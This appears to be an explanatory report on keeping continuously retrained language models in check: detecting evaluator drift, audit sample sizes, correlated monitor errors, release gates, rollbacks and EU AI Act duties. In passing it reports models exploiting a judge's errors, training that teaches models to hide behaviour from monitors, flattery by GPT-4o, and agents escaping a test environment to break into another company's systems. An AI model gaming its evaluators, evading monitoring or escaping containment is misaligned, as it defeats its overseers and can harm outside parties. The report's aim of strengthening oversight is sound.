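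A set of stored answers with known human grades, which Li calls anchors, can isolate changes in the evaluator. Since the answers and their grades stay fixed, only a change in the evaluator can change its scores on them. Li's system used 200 anchors and re-scored one for every five live items. It attributed a change to the evaluator if the anchor scores triggered an alarm before the live scores did, or soon enough afterwards.

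The number of anchors matters because a faulty judge also distorts the live scores. In one simulated test with 50 anchors, re-scored once every 20 items, the live scores usually triggered the alarm first, and the system wrongly attributed 48 of 60 judge changes to the product. With the larger set, re-scored more often, it misattributed none of the 60. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the larger set led to the right diagnosis in 110 of 120 runs on assistant responses and in all 120 on summaries. A lenient judge is harder to notice without anchors, because an alarm that looks for falling quality does not respond to rising scores.

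A small set of anchors can be enough. On assistant responses, Li's system typically needed about 100 re-scored anchors to detect a real version change that had moved average scores by at most 7 points out of 100. The shop could re-score all 200 of its anchors every morning. But the anchors don't show how the evaluator handles new kinds of answer, and someone has to correct the anchors' grades when the returns policy changes.

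A second evaluator can score every answer, which people can't do. Disagreement between the two points to individual answers that one of them has probably misjudged. It also rises when only one of the evaluators changes. Used together, the four checks can often separate faults that look alike in the flag rate:

| Fault | Score distribution | Agreement with people | Anchors | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
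| A vendor changes the judge | Usually shifts | Usually falls | Scores move | Disagrees more |
| The model exploits the judge's errors | May seem to improve | Falls | No change | Disagrees more, unless it shares the errors |
| The returns policy changes but the judge's prompt doesn't | Flags rise once the model gives the new rule | Falls | No change until people correct the grades | Disagrees more if it has the new rule |
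| The model makes more mistakes that the judge catches | Flags rise | Nearly steady | No change | Nearly steady |

Only the last of these is a good reason to start a training round straight away.

### How many answers do people have to check?

Suppose a judge normally agrees with people on 90% of audited answers, and the team wants to know if this falls to 85%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each test and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. With $p_0$ as the normal agreement and $p_1$ as the lower level, the number of answers is

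$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.3 + 0.84 \times 0.357}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 250$$

The constants 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detection. With 250 answers, the alarm goes off when agreement drops below about 87%. About 70 labeled answers are enough to detect a fall to 80%, but detecting a smaller fall, to 88%, takes nearly 1,500. A sample of 300, the size of Netflix's, would catch a fall to 88% only about one week in three.

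Overall agreement is also a poor measure of missed failures when failures are rare. If the invented service's evaluator fell from catching 80% of bad answers to 70%, its agreement with people would fall only from 94.7% to 94.5%. Detecting that drop in random traffic would take nearly 80,000 human checks. Testing the evaluator on bad answers alone would take about 110, but finding that many in random traffic means reading about 5,500 answers. Flagged answers are a quicker source of bad ones, but they include only those the evaluator already caught. A stored set of bad answers is therefore a practical way to test whether the evaluator is catching fewer failures of known kinds, but random audits are still necessary for new kinds.

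Human labels go further if the team combines them with the evaluator's scores. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this called prediction-powered inference. If an audit happens to contain more flagged answers than normal traffic, it probably contains more bad answers too, so the method adjusts the result:

$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \text{bad rate in audit} - \lambda\,(\text{flag rate in audit} - \text{flag rate in all traffic})$$

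Suppose people check 1,000 random answers and find that 23, or 2.3%, are bad. The evaluator flagged 7.5% of those answers but only 6.5% of all traffic, a difference of 1.0 percentage point. With λ at 0.24, the best value for this evaluator, the estimated share of bad answers in all traffic is 2.3 − 0.24 × 1.0, or about 2.1%.

The first version of the method fixed λ at 1. For the invented service, that would make the estimate less precise than ignoring the evaluator, because so many of the evaluator's flags are false. A later version chooses λ from the data. With λ at 0.24, the 1,000 human labels and the evaluator together give an estimate as precise as about 1,220 human labels would give alone. If the evaluator wrongly flagged only 1% of good answers, the best λ would raise that number to nearly 2,000. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, this method doesn't depend on an old calibration, because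 people grade new answers each time.

Li applies the same idea with an expensive judge in place of people. A cheap judge, at an eighth of the price per call, scores every item, and the expensive one scores a sample. When quality fell in a single topic, separate tests for each topic detected the fall, but a test that pooled all topics never did, even with 30% of items in the sample. The shop would have the same reason to track returns and warranties separately, although each topic would then need enough labels of its own.

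### When two evaluators share their mistakes

If two evaluators each miss 20% of bad answers and their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But the mistakes may be correlated. For a miss rate p and a correlation ρ between the misses,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p) = 0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.12$$

when ρ is 0.5. In the invented service, the first evaluator misses 400 bad answers a day. An independent second evaluator would catch 320 of them, while one with correlated errors would catch 160 and leave 240 that neither flags.

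Even an independent second evaluator would mostly raise false alarms. If it also wrongly flags 5% of good answers, it will flag about 5,000 answers a day that the first one passed, and only 320 of these (6.4%) will be bad. That share is too low to treat its verdicts as corrections, but the disagreements are a good way to choose which answers people read, because bad answers are 15 times as common among them as among everything the first evaluator passed. The disagreements can't reveal bad answers that both evaluators miss. If the evaluators' errors are correlated, someone reading a random sample of the answers neither flagged would find about one bad answer in every 380.

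Two LLM judges are likely to share errors if they come from the same model family or read the same criteria. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own system, where the LLM that checks the judge's reasons is from the same family as the judge. Evaluators trained on different data are more useful. For example, the win rates from Meta's two reward models diverged before version 12. For the shop, a program that looks up the return period and compares it with the answer would probably be a better second evaluator than another chatbot, because it's unlikely to misjudge the same answers.

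### Checking a model and training on the check

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott (2025) uses a hypothetical example to argue against adding the monitor's verdicts to the reward, even if the monitor finds failures that the evaluator misses. A team has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals it should, and each idea has a 10% chance of working. The team also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass.

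If the team penalises failing the test during training, nearly every model will pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. If the team instead keeps the test until the end and discards each model that fails, the odds that a passing model is aligned are

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.1} = 1$$

or 50%. The test is the same in both cases, but only in the second does a pass carry information. The price is that only 18% of models pass, so the team should expect to train five or six.

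MacDermott concedes that the advantage depends on how common aligned models are and how much more likely they are to pass the test. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. In practice, teams also use test results to decide what to try next, which gradually makes the test less independent, though he thinks this does much less damage than training on it.

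The calculation also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. A commenter on MacDermott's post objected that alignment may be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes at the first attempt is then still 50% likely to be aligned, but the probability falls to 10% for one that passes after a single failure and to about 1% after two. Successive checkpoints in a retraining loop share most of their weights, data and evaluator, so this objection applies strongly to them, and a checkpoint that passes after several similar ones have failed deserves extra suspicion.

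*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, makes a more basic objection. The chance that a passing model is good depends on two quantities:

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \text{odds before the test}$$

Training on a test usually makes it worse at telling good models from bad, because more bad models pass, but may also produce more good models. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% and left the test useless, the team would be better off than with MacDermott's 50%. The reply also points out that a team may be able to discard very few models. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* likewise argues that training against imperfect measures of good behaviour can help produce it.

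These objections weaken MacDermott's claim that training on such a test is doomed, but they don't restore the test's independence. In the invented service with correlated errors, the two evaluators together catch 1,760 of the 2,000 bad answers a day and miss 240. If the team trains on both sets of verdicts, and the kinds they catch fall by 90%, to 176, while the rest stay at 240, the service gives 416 bad answers a day instead of 2,000. But the two evaluators together now miss 58% of the bad answers, compared with 12% before, so the team needs new evidence to find out how well the service is doing.

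Training against a monitor can teach a model to hide the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect. A retraining loop has to train on some evaluator, so the practical answer is to keep at least one good check out of training.

The monitor's verdicts can also enter the reward indirectly. If the monitor quarantines a whole week of data because the judge was faulty, little information about individual answers reaches the model. If it removes each answer it rates poorly, the model learns from the monitor's selection. Recalibration has a similar effect. Netflix adds its audited texts to the data for tuning the judge, so they are no longer a fair test of the new rubric, and the next check needs fresh ones.

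OpenAI applies the same principle to the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of misconduct. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that, under OpenAI's guidelines, automated graders should not see it, because a model could otherwise learn to evade the monitoring. This separation can fail by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training its Mythos model. The error also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. To check for such a leak, developers can delete the protected text from some examples and recalculate their rewards, which should not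 change.

### Who checks the monitor?

If a monitor has never raised an alarm, the evaluator may be sound or the monitor may be broken. A team can check by deliberately feeding the monitor faulty scores, such as a day of scores from a judge that uses last year's returns policy. Li's experiments take the same approach, using changes whose time and cause are known in advance.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later ran the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had built the expanded system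 after the incident, so this was an easier test than a new kind of failure would be. In September, the system also flagged a live breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

A model added to check the monitor would also need checking, and it may make the same errors. Eventually people have to read answers themselves, and they make mistakes too. The shop can have two auditors check some of the same answers without telling either, and compare audited answers with later evidence, such as whether it accepted the return.

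The people who run the loop may also have reasons to want fewer alarms, since an alarm delays their release. Outsiders can help if they have enough access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models, for a first set of assessments from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the terms. The assessors can examine monitoring systems, training data and checkpoints as each assessment requires. Apollo is asking, among other things, whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that covertly worked against its developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or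 Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

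## What checks should a retrained model pass before release?

A training round can raise the reward as intended and still produce a worse model, for example by damaging skills that the round didn't train. The release gate is the last chance to find this out before users do. Stored tests usually come first because they take only minutes or hours and don't affect users. If the checkpoint passes, it goes to a small share of users and then to everyone.

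### Tests before any user sees the model

An offline suite is a set of stored prompts whose replies are graded against known answers or by a judge. It can detect the loss of any skill the team thought to test. Before its public launch, Meta also had annotators chat with two versions at once. Nie and colleagues continued each conversation with one of the two replies chosen at random, regardless of which one the annotator preferred, so that the conversation history would not favour either version.

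The average score can hide new mistakes. Suppose a new version of the shop's model fixes 600 of its 2,000 daily bad answers but spoils 400 good ones. The total falls to 1,800, but 400 customers a day are worse off. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call these new mistakes negative flips. They studied six updates to open models. In the five main updates, the old versions solved between 121 and 296 problems from one programming set, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. Each update replaced a whole model generation, so a single retraining round should cause fewer flips. Sheng and Lu also tried to predict flips, so that a service could send risky requests to the old version, but no signal worked best for every task and update.

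A small test suite will often miss a small loss in accuracy. Suppose a team tests each version on the same 1,000 questions, and 4% of the results change between versions, some for the better and some for the worse. If the new version is really half a percentage point less accurate, a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate will block it only about one time in five. Blocking it four times in five would take about 10,000 questions.

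The stored questions also have to stay out of training. If the shop trains on the question about returning shoes, a correct answer to the same question in the suite may only mean that the model has memorised it. Nie and colleagues keep the conversations for offline evaluation completely separate from those for training. Splitting the logs by customer wouldn't be enough for the shop, because many customers ask the same thing. It would also have to remove near-copies.

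Safety tests check for harmful replies, including rare ones. If one ordinary answer in 10,000 is dangerous, the invented service gives ten dangerous answers a day, but a test with 3,000 random prompts has a 74% chance of producing none. Red teams therefore write prompts that are likely to provoke harmful replies. Their tests are more useful for learning how the model behaves under attack than for estimating how often ordinary users will come to harm.

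A team must also decide which results can stop a release. OpenAI's GPT-4o update that flattered users had passed its checks. At the time, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress. It has since promised to let such faults block a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good.

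### Tests on live traffic

A canary release sends a small share of traffic to the new model. Suppose the shop sends 1% of its requests to the new checkpoint for an hour, which is about 42 requests. If a fault crashes one request in ten, at least one crash will almost certainly occur in that hour. But if the share of bad answers doubles from 2% to 4%, the expected number rises only from 0.8 to 1.7, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance.

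Some faults also appear only under particular conditions. In March 2026, Anthropic changed its coding tool, Claude Code, to clear the model's older reasoning from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the tool keep clearing it at every later turn, and Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic, the change had passed several human and automated code reviews as well as unit tests, and two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to reproduce. A short canary release would include few sessions that had been idle that long. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) notes that the fault was in the software around the model, so testing a checkpoint without that software would have missed it.

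An A/B test lasts longer and can detect smaller effects, but only in the outcomes it measures. It won't detect a harm that appears after it ends, such as the shop's refusal to take back the shoes on day 45. Even for outcomes it measures, it may need a lot of data. Suppose retraining raises the share of bad answers from 2.0% to 2.2%, which adds 200 bad answers a day. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the shop needs about 64,000 correctly graded answers in each group. If each group gets 10% of the traffic, as is typical at Meta, the test takes more than six days. If the shop counts the evaluator's flags instead, the test takes nearly five weeks, because the false flags add so much noise.

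After full release, rare faults occur often enough to notice, provided users have a way to report them. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse that year. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations, particularly ones that users had not submitted as feedback, so they had trouble finding the examples they needed.

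### Five hours or seven days?

A seven-day A/B test lasts as long as about 34 of Cursor's five-hour retraining rounds. With 10% of traffic in each group, a service could test at most nine checkpoints against the current version at once. Smaller groups would allow more checkpoints, but each test would take longer.

Shortening the test to five hours makes the evidence much weaker. The hypothetical service would collect about 2,100 answers in each group. With the same error rates as before, and even with perfect grading, the smallest increase in bad answers it could reliably detect would be from 2% to about 3.2%. A fast loop therefore has to release most checkpoints based on offline tests, as Jackson and colleagues do at Cursor. Their standard of no significant regressions rules out large losses but can miss small ones.

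### How small losses add up

If the gate lets each version be up to 0.5% worse than the one before, the largest total loss it allows after n rounds is

$$1 - 0.995^n$$

The loss could reach about 16% after 34 rounds, or one week at Cursor's pace, and about 39% after 100 rounds. These are upper limits, not forecasts, since many rounds will improve the model. But a gate that compares each version only with its predecessor can't prevent such a loss.

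Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the gradual decline that can occur when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this problem for software that diagnoses patients. A new version passed if tests showed that its sensitivity and specificity had each fallen by no more than five percentage points and that at least one had improved. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the measure that worsened alternating between versions. Each change looked acceptable on its own, but any two consecutive changes made both measures worse.

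The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved version in two simulations, and the average over time in another where proposals improved quickly:

| New version must pass against | Slow decline | Improvement, then ups and downs | Fast improvement (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| The original version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.779 |
| Every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.753 |
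| No updates allowed | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.682 |

Comparing each new version only with the last one allowed a slow decline. Comparing it only with the original prevented that, but once the software had improved, a later version could lose most of the gain and still pass. Requiring each new version to pass against every approved version prevented both problems, but it slowed approval when the proposals were much better. These simulations used classifiers and assumed that the correct diagnosis was available, so the evidence for approving a chatbot would be noisier.

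A retraining loop can get much of the same protection by comparing each candidate with both the current version and a fixed older one. The team should replace the older version only when a later one clearly beats it, so that the standard doesn't slip. Comparisons on stored tests take little effort. To compare versions on live traffic, the team can keep a small group of users on the older version while everyone else gets each new release.

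This also helps with the conflict between speed and evidence, because an accumulated loss is much easier to detect than the loss from a single round. Suppose users accept half of the older version's suggestions. Detecting a 0.5% loss from one round would take nearly 500,000 suggestions in each group, while detecting the 16% loss accumulated over 34 rounds would take about 500. The team would learn of the problem late and still have to find the rounds that caused it, but a small decline could not continue unnoticed for months.

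### Why a test suite wears out

A suite becomes less reliable as a team uses its results to choose between models. The simplest reason is that the best score is partly luck. If 34 checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 90% and their errors are independent, the best score on a 1,000-question suite will typically be about 92%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a similar effect on Chatbot Arena, which let some companies test several private variants and publish only the best score. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the top score by about 100 points, which on the usual scale corresponds to an expected win rate of 64% against an equal opponent. Submitting several variants helped even when the models were identical or nearly so.

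The damage is greater when earlier results influence what the team tries next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no model could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that happened to match the labels in both sets, and combined the 500 that looked best in training. The model scored over 63% on both sets. Because the analyst had used the test set to choose the attributes, it could no longer reveal that the accuracy was spurious.

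Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the test data. It compares a model's training and test scores. If they are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test score with some random noise and reduces the analyst's remaining budget for such answers. When the budget runs out, the analyst needs new test data. Thresholdout prevented the false result in the experiment with random labels.

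A gate can limit information more simply by reporting only pass or fail. If N is the number of different histories of verdicts that could have led to the current candidate, then with probability 1 − δ its test score is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true score, where n is the number of test cases. With 5,000 cases and δ at 5%, the margin is 1.9 percentage points for the first candidate. After 33 pass-or-fail verdicts there are 2³³ possible histories, and the margin grows to 5.2 points. After a year of five-hour rounds it would be about 35 points, which guarantees almost nothing.

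That is a worst case, and ordinary reuse seems to do much less harm. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reviews cases where researchers built new versions of two heavily used image tests. Accuracy dropped by 3% to 15%, but mostly because the new images were different. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight datasets. Agents told only whether each model beat the best so far did at least as well as agents shown full scores. However, when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 checkpoints scored over 10% better on that data than on separate data.

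Test suites for language models may become unreliable sooner with reuse because they report many scores at once. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that, for a fixed number of criteria, the number of test cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of models submitted. With enough criteria, it grows with the square root. Going from 100 models to 10,000 would double the number of test cases needed under logarithmic growth, but multiply it by ten under square-root growth.

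Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting random combinations of two models and using the feedback to build a final one. When the feedback covered each task separately, the final model ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the feedback showed only averages that set a new record. But these attacks were deliberate and used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions. A loop that produces a checkpoint every five hours would take about 14 months to match the smallest attack and almost 19 years to match the largest. For most services, the greater danger is probably staff or agents who adjust the training until the model passes the suite.

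Meta periodically replaces the prompts it uses to compare model versions. A team that does this should run the fixed older version on the new prompts too, or it will lose its point of comparison. The team can also reserve a separate set of prompts for occasional reviews and keep those results out of everyday decisions.

### What does a rollback have to undo?

Going back to the previous checkpoint is enough only if the team notices the fault at once. Suppose a fault enters the shop's model in version 10, and staff notice it during version 14. Versions 11 to 14 all started from faulty weights, so the last safe checkpoint is version 9. The team needs to record which checkpoint and data each version came from and keep the old checkpoint ready to run. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. A loop that retrains every five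 hours would produce four more checkpoints in that time unless someone paused it.

Restoring the old weights also requires restoring the prompt and other settings used with them. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of models that judge search results, found that changing the model version did much more damage with one prompt than with another, for nearly every model family. Restoring the weights while keeping a prompt written for the newer version could therefore cause new mistakes. In the Claude Code case, restoring old weights would not have fixed any of the problems.

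The reward model may need to be rolled back as well. If it learned from reactions to versions 10 to 14, it may now give the fault high scores, and the next round of training could put the fault back into version 9. The same applies to any other evaluator or calibration that used those data. It is safest to restore the evaluator from before version 10, then retrain it without the suspect data.

Conversations with the faulty version should be quarantined. It would have written 100,000 answers in one day, and some would otherwise enter the next round's training data. The conversations are worth keeping because the failures make good test cases and people can relabel the rest. A rollback can't undo some effects, such as what customers now believe about the returns policy.

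A rollback also removes whatever the newer version did better. In the search study, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, but moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. If a fault is small and easy to contain, correcting it in the current version may do less harm than rolling back. If the fault is serious, the team will usually have to roll back and accept the loss.

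### Should a person approve every round?

People can notice faults that nobody has written a test for, as OpenAI's expert testers did when GPT-4o felt slightly off to them. A person who approves each release can weigh such impressions against good scores and is accountable for the decision. Human approval works well for a company that releases a major update every few months.

At 34 releases a week, a reviewer's approval could easily become a formality. To have an 80% chance of noticing that bad answers had doubled from 2% to 4%, a reviewer would need to read about 390 answers per release. At 30 seconds each, that takes over three hours per release, or about 110 hours a week. A reviewer who reads 20 answers and looks at a dashboard will add little to the automatic tests, but the company may still come to rely on their approval.

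Alternatively, people can approve rules for what the model may learn from, how the reward works, which tests can block a release, how much may change and what stops the loop. Software then approves each round that stays within those rules. But the rules cover only the faults foreseen by the people who wrote them. Cursor's staff, for example, would presumably have approved the reward that led its model to make broken tool calls, because they had designed it.

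For medical software, Feng and colleagues suggest combining automatic approval of quick updates with a full expert review every couple of years. They found that automatic rules could not control errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. A loop that releases several versions a day would need reviews far more often, perhaps weekly, when results against the fixed older version are available. A person should also approve any change to the reward, the evaluator or the gate, because that changes what every later automatic approval means. Between reviews, anyone on duty should be able to stop the loop without proving that the latest checkpoint is faulty.

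## What does the law require of a model that keeps changing?

The European Union's AI Act, US medical-device law and California's law on frontier models require new checks or disclosures once a model has changed enough, but they don't limit how often a company may retrain it. When a retraining loop makes many small changes, what the company must do depends largely on whether those changes count separately or together.

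### Which services are high-risk in the EU?

The AI Act covers any company that offers an AI system or a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its rules on systems that keep learning apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices, or safety components of such products. Others are high-risk because of what people use them for. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas of use as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

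Most chat services fall outside these areas. The shop's model answers questions about returns, so it is not high-risk, and the same seems true of Cursor's coding models and Meta's characters. If the shop used the same model to rank job applicants, however, the shop would become the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company responsible for its compliance. Less formal uses are harder to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of personnel staff who rank candidates themselves but ask a general assistant to summarise and compare the CVs. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, in a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

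The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products.

### The duty to limit feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the Act applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs affect the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also address any such feedback loop with appropriate measures.

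Suppose the shop's hiring model shortlists 55 men for every 45 women from equally large and equally good groups of applicants. If each round uses the shortlist as evidence of merit and multiplies the odds by the same factor again, the fifth version will shortlist 73 men for every 27 women. The Act doesn't prescribe a remedy. The shop could interview some applicants chosen without the model, so that later rounds also include data on people the model would have rejected.

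The Act doesn't define "continue to learn". The phrase clearly fits a model that updates after every conversation, but it may not cover one that stays fixed between retraining rounds. Biased outputs reach the training data in both cases, so the risk is the same, and a cautious provider would assume the duty applies.

The duty is also limited to bias. A steady increase in emojis would hardly count, and a general loss of quality falls under the rest of Article 15. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets the robustness and cybersecurity provisions as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, but also finds legal shortcomings in them.

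Checking for bias can require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law normally restricts. The Omnibus lets companies use such data to check for bias when strictly necessary, particularly where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This permission extends beyond high-risk systems. The shop could therefore use it to check its returns chatbot if the bias might cause serious harm or unlawful discrimination, but it is not required to. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Retraining may later bring the bias back, and the company would then have to collect the data again.

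### When does retraining create a new system?

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. As Schnurr explains, the modified system then counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. Under general EU product guidance, the provider can skip tests of anything the change didn't affect.

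Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn is not substantial if the provider had already determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Article 3(23) also excludes planned changes, so a model retrained in batches should get similar treatment even if it doesn't legally "continue to learn".

For the hiring model, the plan might allow monthly retraining on the last twelve months of applications, as long as no released version falls below 88% accuracy. Retraining within those limits would not need a new assessment. The shop would probably need one if it also used the model for promotions or added an analysis of candidates' videos. Without a plan, it is uncertain whether even routine retraining requires a new assessment. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company retrains a hiring system on fresh data of the same kind, and its performance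 shifts slightly between demographic groups.

The plan should cover the evaluator as well as the model. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses those estimates to set alarm thresholds on the ward. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the second, though unchanged, may then work less well. A retrained model similarly depends on its evaluator. If a vendor updates the evaluator, the model may learn something different even though the rest of the plan stays the same.

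Article 3(23) gives some protection against slow decline, because the reference point is the initial assessment, not the latest release. But the definition refers to "a change" and leaves open whether several small changes count as one. A fixed minimum in the plan avoids this problem. For example, if the minimum is 88% accuracy, the hiring model starts at 90%, and each round lowers its accuracy by 0.5% of the current value, the fifth round takes it below the minimum and the plan no longer covers the release.

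Providers have an incentive to write broad plans because they then need fewer new assessments. A plan that allowed any retraining the judge recommended would let providers retrain quickly, but it would give an assessor almost nothing to check. The Commission may settle some of these questions in its planned guidelines on substantial modification, which it lists in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

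Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply have a grace period, which ends if their design changes significantly. The Act's preamble treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This complicates automatic retraining because an older system may have had no initial assessment in which the provider could have planned for it. Retraining on new data with the same method arguably leaves the design unchanged, while using a new reward or a new kind of input looks more like a design change.

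The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not live testing in real-world conditions. If a candidate stays within the plan, the provider can argue that an A/B test is ordinary use of an assessed system. For other high-risk candidates, Article 60 allows live tests under conditions that generally include an approved testing plan and participants' informed consent. A provider could hardly meet those conditions for a new checkpoint every five hours.

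### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to check that it still complies. Recital 155, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that this helps providers deal sooner with risks from systems that keep learning. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk requirements apply.

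Article 72 doesn't apply to the shop's returns chatbot, but it would apply to its hiring model. The Act doesn't specifically require providers to monitor the evaluator, but a provider that relied on its evaluator's flags could record an improvement while the model was getting worse, as in the earlier example where bad answers rose by a fifth and the flag rate fell. Regular human audits would be much better evidence of compliance.

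### Whose model is it after fine-tuning?

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, even if the service built on the model is not high-risk. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model that generates text as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

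The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to its own model after the start of the main training run as part of the same model. A new checkpoint every five hours is therefore not a new model, but the provider must keep the documentation up to date. The provider must also track the total computation over the model's life, including small retraining rounds. If the total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks.

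If the shop fine-tunes another company's model, it becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is

$$\text{computation for the modification} > \frac{1}{3} \times \text{computation for the original training}$$

If the company can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

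For many language models, training takes roughly six operations per weight per token. Suppose the shop uses a model with 8 billion weights that another company trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. If a round trains on eight answers to each of the day's 6,500 flagged prompts, at 1,000 tokens per answer including the prompt, it uses about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or a thousandth of 1% of the threshold.

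The guidelines leave open whether the shop should add its rounds together. The wording refers to "the modification", which could mean each round separately. But the purpose of the threshold is to identify models that have changed a great deal, and a company could easily avoid it by dividing a large modification into small ones. Adding the rounds therefore seems the better reading, though it matters only for large loops. With the same original model and a round every five hours, the total would reach the threshold as follows:

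| Tokens trained on per round | Rounds to reach the threshold | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 52 million (the shop) | About 96,000 | 55 years |
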